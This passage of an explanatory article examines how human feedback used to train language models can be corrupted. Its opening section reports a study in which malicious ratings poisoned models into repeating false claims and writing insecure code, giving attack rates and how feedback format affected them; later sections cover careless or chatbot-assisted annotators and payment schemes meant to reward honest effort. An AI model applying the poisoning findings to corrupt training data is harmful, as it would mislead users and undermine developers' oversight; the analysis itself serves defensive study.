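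Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in most conversations. When the researchers asked open questions about the false facts, the model usually gave its original answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. The exception was computer code, where 200 malicious ratings were enough to make 60% of its answers insecure. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

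The format of the feedback may also affect how easily it can be gamed. The results above come from KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons, Hillel and colleagues report rates of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call the effects comparable, but judging by these rates, comparisons were considerably harder to exploit. The two methods also train models differently, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

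The researchers tested no defences, and commercial chatbots may have safeguards that these models lacked. A developer could limit how many ratings from one account enter the training data, which should help against an attacker with one account but not against one with hundreds. Checking the claims in highly rated answers would address the problem more directly, because the result wouldn't depend on how many people approved of them.

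### Guessing, or asking a chatbot to do the job

Paid annotators usually have no stake in what the system learns, but they earn more per hour if they hurry. In 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues estimated that if 10% of votes were careless, some models could move by up to five places in Chatbot Arena's rankings.

Developers can look for guessing by checking how often an annotator agrees with others. Suppose honest annotators agree with the majority 70% of the time, guessers agree 50% of the time, and the developer keeps anyone who reaches 60%. With 20 questions, this rule rejects about 11% of honest annotators and keeps 25% of guessers. With 100 questions, the figures fall to about 1% and 3%. The check requires several annotators to answer many of the same questions, which leaves less money for new comparisons.

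Questions with known answers are a cheaper way to check annotators, as long as the answers are facts. A developer can ask which of two letters gives the date the heating failed, and an annotator who reads both will get it right. If the developer instead tests whether annotators prefer the friendlier of two drafts, the check will remove people with different tastes. The annotators who remain will agree more, so the data will seem better than they are.

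Language models can pass most of these checks. In a small test in 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to summarise texts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. They based the estimate on software that detects machine-written text and on records of what the workers typed. Comparisons are harder to check because the worker only clicks on an answer and writes no text. A developer could ask workers to explain their choices in writing, but they could use a language model for that too.

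Unusually close agreement with a popular chatbot suggests that an annotator may be using it to do the task, but it is not proof, because careful people may agree with the chatbot as well. If many annotators use chatbots this way, the developer is paying human wages for an AI's judgments, including its bias toward assertive or wordy answers. Supervised workplaces make this harder, but they also make the group of annotators smaller and less varied.

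### Paying for honest answers

Some payment schemes try to make honest effort the best-paid choice. Paying people simply for agreeing with each other doesn't work, because they could all choose the answer on the left. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed subtracting the agreement that would occur even if people ignored the question. A simple version is:

payment ∝ agreement on the same pair − agreement on different pairs

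Two people who always choose left agree 100% of the time on both shared and different pairs, so they earn nothing. Two people who guess agree 50% of the time on both and also earn nothing. If the software shuffles the answers, two careful annotators might agree on 70% of shared pairs and 50% of different ones, and earn the difference, 0.20.

But two workers who consult the same chatbot might agree on 90% of shared pairs, which would earn them 0.40. The scheme can't detect whether workers agree because of their own judgement or because they used the same chatbot.

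It also penalizes annotators for honestly reporting a minority preference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer friendly messages and 30% prefer firm ones. Someone who prefers firm messages and says so will agree with a random colleague 30% of the time, for an average payment of 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. The same person would average 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 by pretending to prefer friendly messages. The developer would then lose evidence of the disagreement, which a system serving many kinds of users needs to learn.

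Kleine Buening and colleagues describe another approach, which weights each labeller by their past accuracy. It has the same difficulty, because matters of taste have no right answer to measure accuracy against.

Other schemes accept that people disagree, and charge each person for the harm their answers cause to others. In the example with politeness and detail, the first labeller gained 0.25 by lying, while the second lost 0.5. If the first labeller had to pay that 0.5, lying would leave them 0.25 worse off. However, the developer would need to express everyone's preferences in money, and some annotators or users would have to pay to give feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the median instead because they think such payments are often impractical.
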